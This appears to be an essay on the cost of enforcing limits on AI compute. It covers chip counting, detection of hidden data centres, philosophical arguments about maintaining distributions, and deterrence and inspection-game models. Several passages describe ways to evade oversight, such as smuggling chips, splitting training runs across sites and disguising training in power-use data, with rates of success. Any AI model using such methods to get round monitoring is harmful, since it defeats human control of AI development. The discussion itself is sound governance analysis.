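# The cost of enforcing limits on AI compute, and whether it grows over time

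## What limits on compute are, and what enforcing them involves

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and the word also refers to the chips that supply it. A limit on compute is a rule about how much of it a person, firm or country may use, own or buy. No treaty sets such a limit today, but governments restrict some chip exports and require some developers to report large training runs. Researchers have drafted agreements that would go much further. The cost of enforcing a limit depends partly on whether it needs many inspections at the start and few afterwards, or more inspectors every year.

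An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, describes how more training compute has generally produced more capable models, with occasional surprising leaps. Regulators can estimate how much compute a planned training run will take before the model exists, when they cannot yet measure its danger directly.

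The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Pistillo and colleagues compare this total to the distance a car has travelled; the car's speed corresponds to FLOP per second. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a four followed by 24 zeros.

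AI hardware can be measured in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from the specifications used in this measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI in December 2025. One million H100-equivalents would let a developer carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time.

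### Why regulators look at chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to regulate than data, code and finished models, which are easier to copy than to control. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, and enough power and cooling to run them. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, which is impossible with a published algorithm. An inspector can also count chips and look up their speed.

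AI chip production depends on a few firms. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the chips. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

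Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this case. A satellite photograph can show a data centre but not what its chips are doing, and most data centres mix AI with other work. A regulator can count chips once and then update the count, but knowing how they are used takes continuing access or trustworthy records.

### Four kinds of rule, and a fifth that is not a limit

A cap on training runs forbids any run that uses more than a set total of FLOP. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour a halt to the most advanced AI development, prohibits new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. Even a modest cluster will reach any total if it runs for long enough, so an enforcer has to know what a group of chips is doing and for how long.

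A cap on holdings forbids anyone to keep more than a set number of chips outside a monitored facility (a declared data centre whose chips are open to inspection). The same draft sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This supports the training cap by slowing any training done outside monitored facilities. At half of Nvidia's stated speed for 8-bit work, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. To enforce the cap on holdings, the enforcer must know where chips are, even in groups small enough to fit in an office.

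Restrictions on buyers apply at the point of sale. The main current example is US controls on exports of AI chips to China. Officials check who is buying the chips rather than what the chips are used to compute. Their difficulty begins after the sale, when a chip can end up with a forbidden user.

Reallocation changes who gets compute, through quotas, priority, permits or subsidies. One version that Sastry and colleagues discuss is a "compute reserve", in which governments buy most or all leading chips at market price, then resell or lease them at a pace they choose. Another sets aside cloud capacity at subsidised prices for poorer countries. People want to get into these schemes rather than avoid them, so officials have to check that the compute reaches the intended users and that nobody else benefits.

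A reporting threshold and a cap are both set as a quantity of FLOP, but a developer is allowed to exceed a reporting threshold. Pistillo and colleagues treat such a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set one at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act contains another. Reporting honestly takes some staff time and sacrifices some secrecy, whereas obeying a cap means not building the model. Developers therefore have a much weaker motive to hide under a reporting rule, and good compliance with one is poor evidence that a cap would be cheap to enforce.

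### The steps of enforcement, and who pays

Public bodies bear the enforcement cost, which is what they spend on finding and punishing violations. Firms under the rule bear the compliance cost, which is what they spend or give up to obey the rule and prove it. Other people lose privacy, or lose uses of AI that the rule prohibits. How much each group bears varies from step to step.

Enforcement starts with declaration, in which owners list their chips and makers and resellers register transfers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to bring most existing capacity under control when an agreement starts. Firms do the paperwork, and the public body keeps the register. It has to protect the register because a leak would harm the firms that reported honestly, and Sastry and colleagues warn that records of who is computing what would attract both commercial and foreign spies.

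The next task is finding undeclared facilities, and the public body pays nearly all of the cost. The difficulty depends heavily on a facility's size. By Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, satellites can pick out a facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws some 10 megawatts, because its cooling equipment looks unusual on such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the whole installation fits inside a 12-metre container. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source study. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberate concealment would make detection harder.

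Monitoring how chips are used is the most intrusive step. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have ongoing physical access to chips. Cameras, power meters and repeat runs of declared work could supplement the inspectors. Firms lose machine time and secrecy, and customers who rent chips in the cloud may have an outsider examine work that contains private data. Limits also cause losses even if every party complies. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

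An alarm, a tip or an unusual electricity bill leads to an investigation. In the hardest cases, investigators carry out a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site that another party suspects of a violation. The cost of investigations depends heavily on how often suspicions are wrong, because innocent firms have to admit inspectors too.

The last step in enforcement is to penalise violators through fines, prosecution, withdrawal of access to chips, or sanctions if the violator is a state. A public body pays for the lawyers and the diplomacy, but switching off a data centre also cuts off its customers. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis stops at detection, so their favourable findings about monitoring known chips and tracking new ones don't cover penalties, which may be the most politically difficult step.

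### Why the burden might grow

The first pressure on a compute cap is algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. A cap fixed in FLOP therefore permits more capable models each year. Regulators can accept the weaker protection, or lower the cap and bring smaller sites and more actors into scope. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the cap falls, searching for hidden sites is the first measure to fail. They find that tracking new chips and monitoring known ones remain workable, though monitoring becomes more expensive.

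How much this matters depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. Sastry and colleagues note that each year's most capable models may keep needing more compute, even as the previous year's abilities come to need less. If only the most capable models are dangerous, supervisors can keep watching a handful of large developers as their compute use grows. If a fixed ability is dangerous, such as help with designing a pathogen, the number of people who can reach it keeps growing, and tracking the most capable models doesn't show who they are.

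The number of chips is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. It also finds that the capacity they add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The number of inspectors may not have to grow in proportion, because each visit covers more compute if the same five companies put the chips into ever larger buildings.

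Violators also adapt, and their adaptation is harder to forecast than the other two pressures. They can smuggle chips, rent them abroad, combine slower chips that no rule covers, or split one training run across many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a RAND model in which a large run could in theory pass as dozens of small ones, each using a modest amount of compute. The paper also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who holds that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require control of computing in general. His objection goes too far for current frontier training, which still depends on dense clusters, but it would be serious if training over ordinary long-distance networks caught up.

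### Why it might shrink

Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if every new chip goes from the factory into a monitored facility, the search for hidden capacity is necessary only when an agreement begins. Hidden chips would also make up a shrinking share of the total, since production grows so fast. But as training gets more efficient, a hidden stock that was too small to matter in the first year could become large enough to matter by the fifth.

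Repeated enforcement tasks should cost less as governments gain experience. For the first inspection of a data centre, lawyers and engineers have to settle what an inspector may see, and inspectors can reuse that answer in later inspections. Governments have very little experience with compute rules, so they have plenty left to learn, and nobody has yet measured how quickly the savings arrive.

More evidence supports automation, most of it from laboratories and simulations. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for detecting training from its rhythm in a facility's electricity use. On simulated data, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step was effective. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute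 observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In small-scale tests, the disguise also took 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well. If the daily false-alarm rate held in real data centres, a supervisor monitoring a thousand day-long workloads that involved no training would have about one false alarm to investigate.

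*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) pursues the same saving with a classifier meant to preserve the privacy of law-abiding operators. A more drastic idea is to build enforcement into the chip, which would slow or stop unless a regulator renewed its licence. Sastry and colleagues think this could replace some costly physical enforcement but call it highly speculative. It would also introduce a control that hackers or an abusive government might take over, and part of the cost would move from inspectors to chip designers and their customers.

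Firms may also comply partly out of habit. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, so requiring them to keep usage records adds little work. A firm that has hired compliance staff and written procedures may keep complying without much thought. It is less clear that habit would outweigh the rewards of a forbidden frontier model, since the firms with the most to gain from a violation are also the best able to plan one.

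### What the evidence has to settle

The annual cost of enforcement is roughly the number of chips, sites and firms covered times the cost of checking each, plus the cost of searching for undeclared capacity and dealing with violations. The cost of tracking new chips should grow more slowly than new computing capacity, because inspectors count chips and chips get faster. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power was twice as high. If tracking costs did rise in step with new capacity, at 2.5 times a year, the cost per unit of capacity would have to fall by 60% a year to keep the total constant.

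Whether enforcement must be permanent is a separate question from whether its cost grows. A rule could need inspectors forever at a steady or falling cost, as many ordinary safety rules do. It could also be cheap to enforce for a decade and then become unenforceable within a few years. Comparing costs between years means little unless the level of protection stays the same, because any cap looks inexpensive if regulators let it become ineffective. The evidence has to show whether the cost of maintaining the same protection for another year rises or falls, including losses to firms and the public as well as inspectors' wages.

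## The philosophical argument that a fixed distribution needs constant interference

Long before there was any compute to limit, political philosophers argued that people who are free to work and trade will upset any fixed division of property. A government that wants to preserve the division must therefore keep intervening. If the same is true of every limit on what people own, a compute limit will always need enforcers, however good their technology becomes.

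### Why equal shares come apart

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), treats rules of property as justified by their usefulness. Nobody bothers to divide up something that nature supplies without limit, such as air. Hume also judges equality by its results, and he concedes much in its favor. If nature's gifts were divided equally and improved by industry, everyone would have the necessities and most of the comforts of life. Departures from equality take more satisfaction from the poor than they add to the rich. Sparta had an imperfect form of equality, and many Greek cities carried out laws to redistribute land.

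Hume objects that equal possessions become unequal as soon as people use them, because people differ in "art, care, and industry". A government could suppress those qualities, but Hume thinks this would make the whole community destitute. If it instead lets people work and corrects the results, it needs "the most rigorous inquisition" (close inquiry) to catch each inequality at its "first appearance", and very harsh courts to punish offenders and restore equal shares. Suppressing effort is a compliance cost, while watching and punishing are enforcement costs, and Hume argues that a government can avoid one kind of cost but not both.

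Hume also worries that officials with so much authority would soon become tyrants and play favourites. He adds that it is unclear who could hold such authority, because equal property weakens the magistrates who would have to use it. These worries are in tension, since the first is that inspectors would be too strong and the second is that they would be too weak. Hume relies on historians and common sense, and describes no government that tried to police equality and failed. The Spartan case, which he reports at second hand, even counts a little against him. His claim that skill upsets equal shares is hard to dispute, but he gives no way to tell how much inspection it would take to restore them.

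### Free exchange and Wilt Chamberlain

In *Distributive Justice*, the seventh chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) extends the argument beyond equality to almost any rule about who should have what. He calls a principle historical if the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about. Under an end-state principle, justice depends only on who holds what. A patterned principle makes shares vary with some feature of people, such as need, effort or moral merit. A principle can be both historical and patterned. For example, distribution by moral merit depends on what people did in the past, but it still requires their shares to match their merit. For convenience, Nozick also counts end-state principles as patterned.

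Nozick's own theory is historical but not patterned. A person is entitled to a holding if they acquired it fairly when nobody owned it, or received it by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. A further principle covers the repair of past injustices. Under these principles, gifts, wages, gambling wins and inheritances can produce any distribution of wealth, and the outcome is just if every step was just.

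To show what is wrong with requiring a distribution to fit a pattern, Nozick asks the reader to imagine that society has reached the reader's favourite distribution, D1. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star of the time, signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket to a home game. Over the season a million people attend, each dropping a quarter into a box with his name on it. He ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has, and the new distribution, D2, no longer fits the pattern. Yet the spectators were entitled to their quarters under D1 and gave them up willingly, and everyone who stayed at home has what they had before. Nozick asks on what grounds anyone could complain of injustice.

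He concludes that keeping a pattern in place requires continuous interference in people's lives. The government must either stop people from making transfers or keep taking back what they transferred. He argues that people could maintain the pattern voluntarily only if three unlikely conditions held: everyone wanted the pattern more than anything else, each person knew which of their own actions would upset it, and people far apart coordinated.

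*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* is more cautious than its most famous example suggests. Nozick allows that some very weak patterns may survive free exchange. He writes that it would be better to prove a theorem about which patterns are unstable, but he offers only the conjecture that any pattern is either unstable or one his own theory would satisfy anyway. In a footnote, he leaves open whether an "invisible-hand process" could restore some pattern without anyone enforcing it.

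The argument combines an empirical claim, that upkeep takes continual and therefore costly action, with a moral claim, that this action wrongs people. Either could be true without the other. Even if collecting a tax took no effort or money, Nozick would still put it "on a par with forced labor". Laws against murder need police indefinitely, but hardly anyone thinks enforcing them is wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick (1938—2002)*, he accepted practical arguments against big government but rested his case mainly on respect for individual rights. Estimating the cost of a compute limit requires the empirical claim, which he supported less than the moral one.

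### Upkeep without policing each exchange

John Rawls, whose theory of justice Nozick attacks later in the same chapter, replied that principles of justice apply to a society's basic institutions, such as its property law, taxes and inheritance rules. People who know these rules in advance can then trade as they like. Julian Sanchez, in a discussion of the two philosophers, explains that this covers Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. The principle is a standard for judging how institutions are designed, not a separate test for officials to run on each new distribution.

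In the Chamberlain example, the number of inspections, and therefore the cost of enforcement, depends on where in the chain of exchanges the government acts. To stop the transfers, it would have to police a million payments of 25 cents. With a 40% income tax, it could ignore the spectators and collect $100,000 from Chamberlain through one tax return.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls accepts that many separately fair bargains can, over time, erode the conditions that made them fair, so institutions have to keep making corrections. Nozick had anticipated something like this, since he counts periodically taking people's holdings as interference, as well as blocking transfers. Rawls therefore has a good answer to the charge that patterns require officials to meddle in everything, but he agrees with Nozick that officials must keep intervening indefinitely.

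Laws normally need permanent enforcement, even in the minimal state that Nozick favours. As Sanchez points out, that state must police theft and fraud, undo unjust transfers and collect taxes to pay for all this, so it too interferes continuously with things people choose to do. A defender of Nozick can answer that police act against people who violated someone's rights, whereas redistribution falls on people who did nothing wrong. This moral difference does not affect the size of the police budget.

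### Whether the interference is wrong

In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, first published in 1977, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (1995) set out to refute Nozick's main argument against socialism. He argued that a person willing to pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play is not necessarily willing for Chamberlain to have that money together with everyone else's. Citizens who value an equal society might well decide that the game isn't worth creating a new class of rich people, and refuse to pay. Cohen also argued that the exchange affects people outside it, because what a person can do with their share depends on what others hold. One reason to limit holdings, in his view, is to stop anyone from gaining unacceptable power over others.

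Cohen's other reply is that private property also limits liberty, because it involves force against people who don't own it. Chris Freiman, who argues against Cohen in *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, illustrates the point with someone who walks into Yankee Stadium without a ticket and gets thrown out. Chamberlain's quarters depend on the same kind of force, because few people would pay if they could walk in free. In Cohen's view, a pattern and a free market are both enforced systems, and the pattern may leave most people freer.

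This reply is strong against the moral claim but weaker against the empirical one. Citizens who prefer equality can still buy tickets, because 25 cents makes no visible difference to the distribution. They may need a binding rule, with checks on compliance, to get the result they all want. AI developers could be in a similar position if each would accept a cap provided that its rivals kept to it. Their support would reduce violations, but they would still want inspectors, because each would need proof that the others were complying.

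In *Libertarianism without Foundations* (1975), his review of the book, Thomas Nagel objects that Nozick starts from very strong individual rights and never explains where they come from. Even if it is clear that nobody should assault one person to benefit others, it doesn't follow that people have an equally strong right to keep all of their earnings, whatever good a tax could do. The question remains open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* lists the underpinning "(if any)" of these rights among the four topics in the book that most deserve discussion.

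Nagel also thought that the Chamberlain example assumes what it is meant to prove. Nozick treats D1 as a distribution of absolute ownership, which people would never have had under an egalitarian system. They would have held their quarters subject to taxes and other conditions, so Chamberlain would receive money that already carried those conditions. A government could similarly attach terms to chips before their first sale. A buyer who accepted inspection as part of the purchase has less reason to complain than an owner whose chips become subject to it years later. But somebody still has to check that buyers honour the terms, so setting them early weakens the moral complaint without reducing the cost of enforcement.

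The dispute continues. Jacobin's *How Capitalism Undermines Freedom* (2024) presents Cohen's essay as a refutation of Nozick, while *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society* (2026), from the libertarian Mises Institute, defends Nozick's example against two of its best-known criticisms. The empirical claim can be assessed without resolving this disagreement.

### Equal shares, subsidies and ceilings on compute

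Hume and Nozick wrote about property in general, so applying their argument to compute is an inference. The argument's strength depends on the kind of rule.

The argument applies most fully to a strict equal share. Suppose that a hundred laboratories each receive 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that 99 of them rent a tenth of their capacity to the one with the best researchers. That laboratory can then use 109,000, about twelve times as much as each of the others. Every rental was voluntary, as the ticket sales were. Because customers can use rented chips over a network, the chips stay where they are, and an inspector who counted the hardware in each building would find equal shares. To keep the shares equal in practice, the supervisor would have to examine every rental contract. Hume's point about skill also applies, because a laboratory with better algorithms gets more capable models from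 the same chips. If the aim was equal capability, the supervisor would have to keep changing the shares as well.

The empirical claim largely doesn't apply to a subsidy. When a government buys computing time for university laboratories, it adds to their holdings and doesn't need to know what anyone else holds. It promises no particular distribution, so later trades can't upset one. Nozick would object to the taxes that pay for the scheme, but that objection is part of the moral claim. Officials do have to check that applicants qualify, and if they forbid resale, they have to watch what recipients do with the time. The work grows if the government guarantees every laboratory a minimum amount at all times, since it must then top up those that sell or lose their share. It also grows if officials try to reward the most deserving. Hume thought that a rule giving the most property to the most virtuous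 would never settle who gets what, because merit is hard to discern and people overrate their own.

A ceiling falls between these cases. In *The most blasphemous idea in contemporary discourse*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2019) defends a ceiling on the income and wealth that any person can hold. Free exchange can breach a ceiling, as Chamberlain's quarters show, so Nozick's argument applies. But most exchanges leave everyone well below it. If each of the hundred laboratories had a ceiling of 50,000 H100-equivalents, 99 of them could rent and trade without attracting attention, and the supervisor could concentrate on the one accumulating capacity.

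The supervisor still needs some information about holders below the ceiling, because Chamberlain could have the quarters paid to his relatives, and a developer could hold chips through several companies. The height of the ceiling matters even more. As it gets lower, a larger number of ordinary exchanges could breach it, and the supervisor's work gets closer to policing equal shares. Scher and colleagues would set their ceiling at only 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

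Rawls's method of periodic correction also suits limits on chip holdings better than limits on training. A tax can reverse last year's gain in wealth, but taking chips away after a training run doesn't undo the model. Ten thousand H100s, running at half their stated speed for 8-bit work, would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the same proposal in a little over a day. A yearly return would be enough to keep holdings roughly in line with a quota, but it would come far too late to stop a forbidden run on such a cluster. A cap on training therefore needs something closer to Hume's idea of watching for inequality on its "first appearance".

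A cap meant to prevent harm may not be a principle of distribution. Nozick notes that owning a knife doesn't entitle anyone to leave it in another person's chest. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* deals separately with "preventive restraint", meaning restrictions, such as gun control, that reduce the risk of people violating others' rights. He is unsure whether justice rules these out, but he is more willing to allow them when harm could follow without anyone making a further decision to do wrong. By that test, he would find it easier to justify stopping a training run that might produce an uncontrollable system than one whose product is dangerous only if somebody misuses it.

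For Nozick, even when people may prohibit something for their own security, they must compensate those whom the prohibition disadvantages, many of whom would have harmed nobody. Under a compute cap, the public would therefore bear part of the developers' losses. This compensation could rise every year as the forbidden models became more valuable, even if the number of inspectors stayed the same.

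## Economic models of deterrence and inspection

Economists who study crime have a way to estimate how much interference it takes to keep people's holdings to a pattern, which Hume and Nozick did not provide. They assume that a person thinking of breaking a rule weighs the gain against the chance and size of the penalty. They then work out how often an enforcer has to catch violators before obeying becomes the better choice.

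In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Gary Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. He asks how many offences a society should tolerate, given that police, courts and prisons cost money. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), George Stigler describes the goal of enforcement as the degree of compliance that society "believes it can afford".

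### How often inspectors have to look

Suppose a firm gains g by breaking a compute rule, but loses that gain and pays a penalty F if inspectors catch it. If the probability of detection is p, breaking the rule earns the firm (1 − p)g − pF on average. Obeying earns it nothing extra, so breaking the rule is unprofitable once p exceeds g/(g + F). If there are N sites, and each inspection costs c and never misses a violation, the yearly enforcement cost is about N × c × p.

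Suppose that each of 1,000 sites could gain half the value of its chips by diverting them to a forbidden buyer. The penalty is twice the chips' value, a multiple that US export law also uses in its limit on civil fines. To deter diversion, the probability of detection has to exceed 0.5/(0.5 + 2), or 20%, which takes 200 inspections a year. If scarcity doubles the gain, the required probability rises to 1/3, or 33%. If the number of sites also grows to 10,000, inspectors have to make 3,333 visits a year, at about 17 times the original cost.

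| | Penalty of twice the chips' value | Penalty of four times the chips' value |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of half the value, 1,000 sites | 20%, or 200 inspections | 11%, or 111 inspections |
| Gain equal to the value, 1,000 sites | 33%, or 333 inspections | 20%, or 200 inspections |
| Gain equal to the value, 10,000 sites | 33%, or 3,333 inspections | 20%, or 2,000 inspections |

The heavier penalty reduces the number of inspections by 40% to 44% in every row, but the cost still rises 18-fold, slightly more than before, because it starts from a lower base. Growth slows only if the penalty rises with the gain. If the government had doubled the penalty when scarcity doubled the gain, the detection probability could have stayed at 20%, and the cost would have risen tenfold, in line with the number of sites.

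A limit can itself cause scarcity, as with cigarettes. Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman (2016) report in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* that taxes on a carton were $55.50 higher in New York City than in Virginia, and that this gap supported a sizeable smuggling trade. (The tobacco company Altria paid for the study, though the paper states that no funder had editorial control.) A tighter limit on chips would similarly raise the price that prohibited buyers will pay.

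Real inspectors also miss some violations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who checks 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in those 8. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit, and 69% over three yearly audits. If compute inspectors also noticed 80% of violations at the sites they visited, they would need to visit 25% of sites to have a 20% chance of detecting a given violation. More visits help little if inspectors rarely recognise violations or don't know that a site exists. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether better methods could find small hidden clusters or whether some clusters are too small for any method.

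The chance of detection also depends on how long the violation lasts. A hidden stock of chips that lasts three years gives inspectors three chances to find it, so a yearly detection probability of about 7% adds up to 20%, provided that late detection still eliminates the whole gain. A training run that ends within days gives them one chance at most, unless it leaves records.

Stigler adds that any real system will punish some innocent people, which weakens deterrence because obeying no longer keeps a person safe. In the example above, if the enforcer wrongly fined 5% of honest sites each year, the detection probability would have to rise from 20% to 24%.

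This formula differs from Becker's own account of costs, and the difference affects whether enforcement has to be permanent. As a first approximation, Becker makes the cost depend on the number of convictions, so a population that has stopped offending costs little to police. But inspectors can't tell in advance which sites are honest, so they have to keep visiting even if nobody is breaking the rules. Stigler gives an example in which most visits went to honest firms. In fiscal year 1966, the US Federal Trade Commission inspected 12,625 plants to check labels on furs and textiles, and settled 213 cases, at a cost of $1.27 million plus overhead. Before overhead, that is about $100 per plant or $6,000 per case. Stigler complained that the commission had no criterion for how much of this work to do. He also argued that the total cost of enforcing economic regulation should include firms' compliance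 costs, which agencies like the commission ignored.

### Why governments don't rely on enormous fines

Becker noted that a fine only transfers money, whereas catching offenders uses labour and equipment. If offenders care only about the average penalty, the cheapest policy is therefore a very large fine with a very small chance of being imposed. With a penalty of 100 times the chips' value, the case in the first row of the table would require only about five inspections a year.

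Becker gives reasons why the largest possible penalty might not be the best one. People with experience of the courts generally think that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his theory, that means offenders like taking risks, and a government then does better with a moderate chance of a moderate penalty. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict if the punishment seems excessive. Garvie and Keeler (1994) mention work suggesting that the largest possible fine may also not be the best one when people dislike risk.

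Fines are also limited by what a violator can pay. A smuggler can put its chips in a company with no other assets, and fining that company 100 times the chips' value would achieve no more than fining it everything it owns. Prison avoids this problem, but Becker points out that it costs the public money as well as hurting the offender.

Stigler's objection, which economists call marginal deterrence, is more important for a compute cap. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Similarly, a developer that faces closure for exceeding a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP by 1% has no further reason to stop before 10²⁵. The expected penalty therefore has to keep rising with the size of the violation. But if penalties have a ceiling, the government has to keep those for smaller violations well below it. Because those penalties are lower, it needs more inspections to deter the smaller violations.

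### When inspectors respond to violators

The models so far assume that the enforcer chooses a detection probability and keeps to it. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that this is a mistake. The chance of meeting a police patrol depends on how many people speed, whereas the chance of rain doesn't depend on whether people stay indoors. He calls treating a responsive opponent as part of nature the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy."

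His alternative is the inspection game. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) set out a simple version in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. An inspector pays k for each inspection and earns a reward r for each violator it catches. If nobody violates, inspectors lose k on every inspection, so they stop. People then gain by violating, and once they start, inspections become worthwhile again. No fixed pair of choices is stable. In the only equilibrium, each side mixes its two options at rates that leave the other side with no reason to prefer either of its own.

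Inspectors are indifferent between visiting a site and skipping it when the share of sites in violation equals k/r, the cost of an inspection divided by the value of catching a violator. Sites are indifferent between violating and complying when the share that inspectors visit equals g/(g + F), as in the deterrence formula, where g is the gain from violating and F is the penalty. If catching a violator is worth ten times the cost of an inspection, 10% of sites violate, and with the original gain and penalty, inspectors visit 20% of sites. If the government doubles the penalty, sites violate less at first, but inspectors respond by making fewer visits until the visit rate has fallen to 11% and violations have returned to 10%.

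In both models, heavier penalties reduce the cost of inspection, but in Tsebelis's model they don't improve compliance. There, a government that wants fewer violations has to change what inspectors gain or lose. If cheaper monitoring technology halved k, the cost of each inspection, the violation rate would fall from 10% to 5%, and total spending on inspections would also halve.

The result depends on the inspectors preferring not to inspect honest sites. Tsebelis shows that it still holds under several other changes to the model, such as when players don't know each other's payoffs or adapt by trial and error. He argues that it holds even if the police commit to a patrol rate first, because they will want to cut back once frequent patrols have stopped all speeding. But a law or treaty could fix the number of inspections and pay for them in advance. The parties to a compute agreement might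 also value inspections that find no violations, as evidence of their rivals' compliance. In either case the inspectors would keep visiting honest sites, and the simple deterrence formula would apply again.

Other researchers have questioned Tsebelis's assumptions. In an exchange with him (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), one critic argued that he should have modelled a repeated game, and the other that two players are too few. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded that his result holds in some cases but not in others. In *Does Punishment Matter*, Pradiptyo (2007) rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

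The direct evidence is mixed. Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This supports him only weakly, because a lack of clear evidence is compatible with many theories. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarises laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment reduced inspection, as Tsebelis predicted, but offenders also responded to the punishment more than they should have in equilibrium.

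Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated inspectors and citizens who copy whichever of their peers are doing better. In finite populations, chance fluctuations eventually push everyone towards crime or everyone away from it, and high penalties make the second outcome much more likely. But when inspectors are extremely rare, the size of the penalty makes no difference. If the crime rate starts below the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching a criminal (k/r), inspectors find too little crime to justify their effort and stop inspecting, and crime then takes over. International inspectors are unlikely to copy one another in this way, but a legislature that cut the inspectorate's budget after several years with few violations would produce much the same sequence.

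### Choosing whom to inspect

Inspectors can also save money by using what they know about each firm. Winston Harrington's 1988 model, which grew out of pollution control, divides firms into two groups. Inspectors seldom visit the first group. A firm caught violating moves to the second group, which they visit often, and returns to the first only after inspectors find it in compliance.

A hypothetical example shows why this can work. Compliance costs $100 a year, the largest legal fine is $150, and inspectors visit 10% of the first group and 50% of the second each year. A violator in the second group pays an average of $75 a year in fines, which is less than the cost of complying, so a firm that cared only about this year would violate. A firm that plans ahead will comply there, because passing an inspection returns it to the first group, where violating costs an average of $15 a year in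 fines. If firms count next year's costs at 90% of this year's, they comply whenever they are in the second group, which is about a sixth of the time. The same number of inspections assigned at random would cover 17% of firms a year and produce no compliance.

The weakness of targeting is that the firms violate the other five-sixths of the time. Extra pollution in some years may be tolerable, but if a compute cap is meant to prevent even one dangerous training run, violations by firms with good records are not acceptable. Targeting also relies on a firm's past record, which a smuggler can escape by starting a new company.

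Police sometimes concentrate their effort by time or place instead. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that irregular periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best policy, and report support for their theory in Belgian traffic data. The threshold in the deterrence formula suggests one reason. If each of 1,000 sites is deterred only by a chance of detection of at least 20%, and there is money for only 100 inspections, spreading them evenly gives each site a 10% chance and deters nobody. Announcing that all 100 will fall on 500 named sites raises the chance at those sites to 20% and deters them. With compute, however, violators could move their chips to the other 500 sites or rent capacity there.

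### A burst of enforcement

Of the models of deterrence, the one in Kleiman and Kilmer's *The dynamics of deterrence* (2009) gives the most reason to hope that enforcement costs won't keep rising. They argue that the same people under the same rule can settle into either a high or a low rate of violation. The enforcer can punish only a few people, so each violator runs little risk when many people violate but is almost certain to be punished when hardly anyone does. A temporary increase in enforcement can therefore move the group from the high rate to the low one, which then sustains itself.

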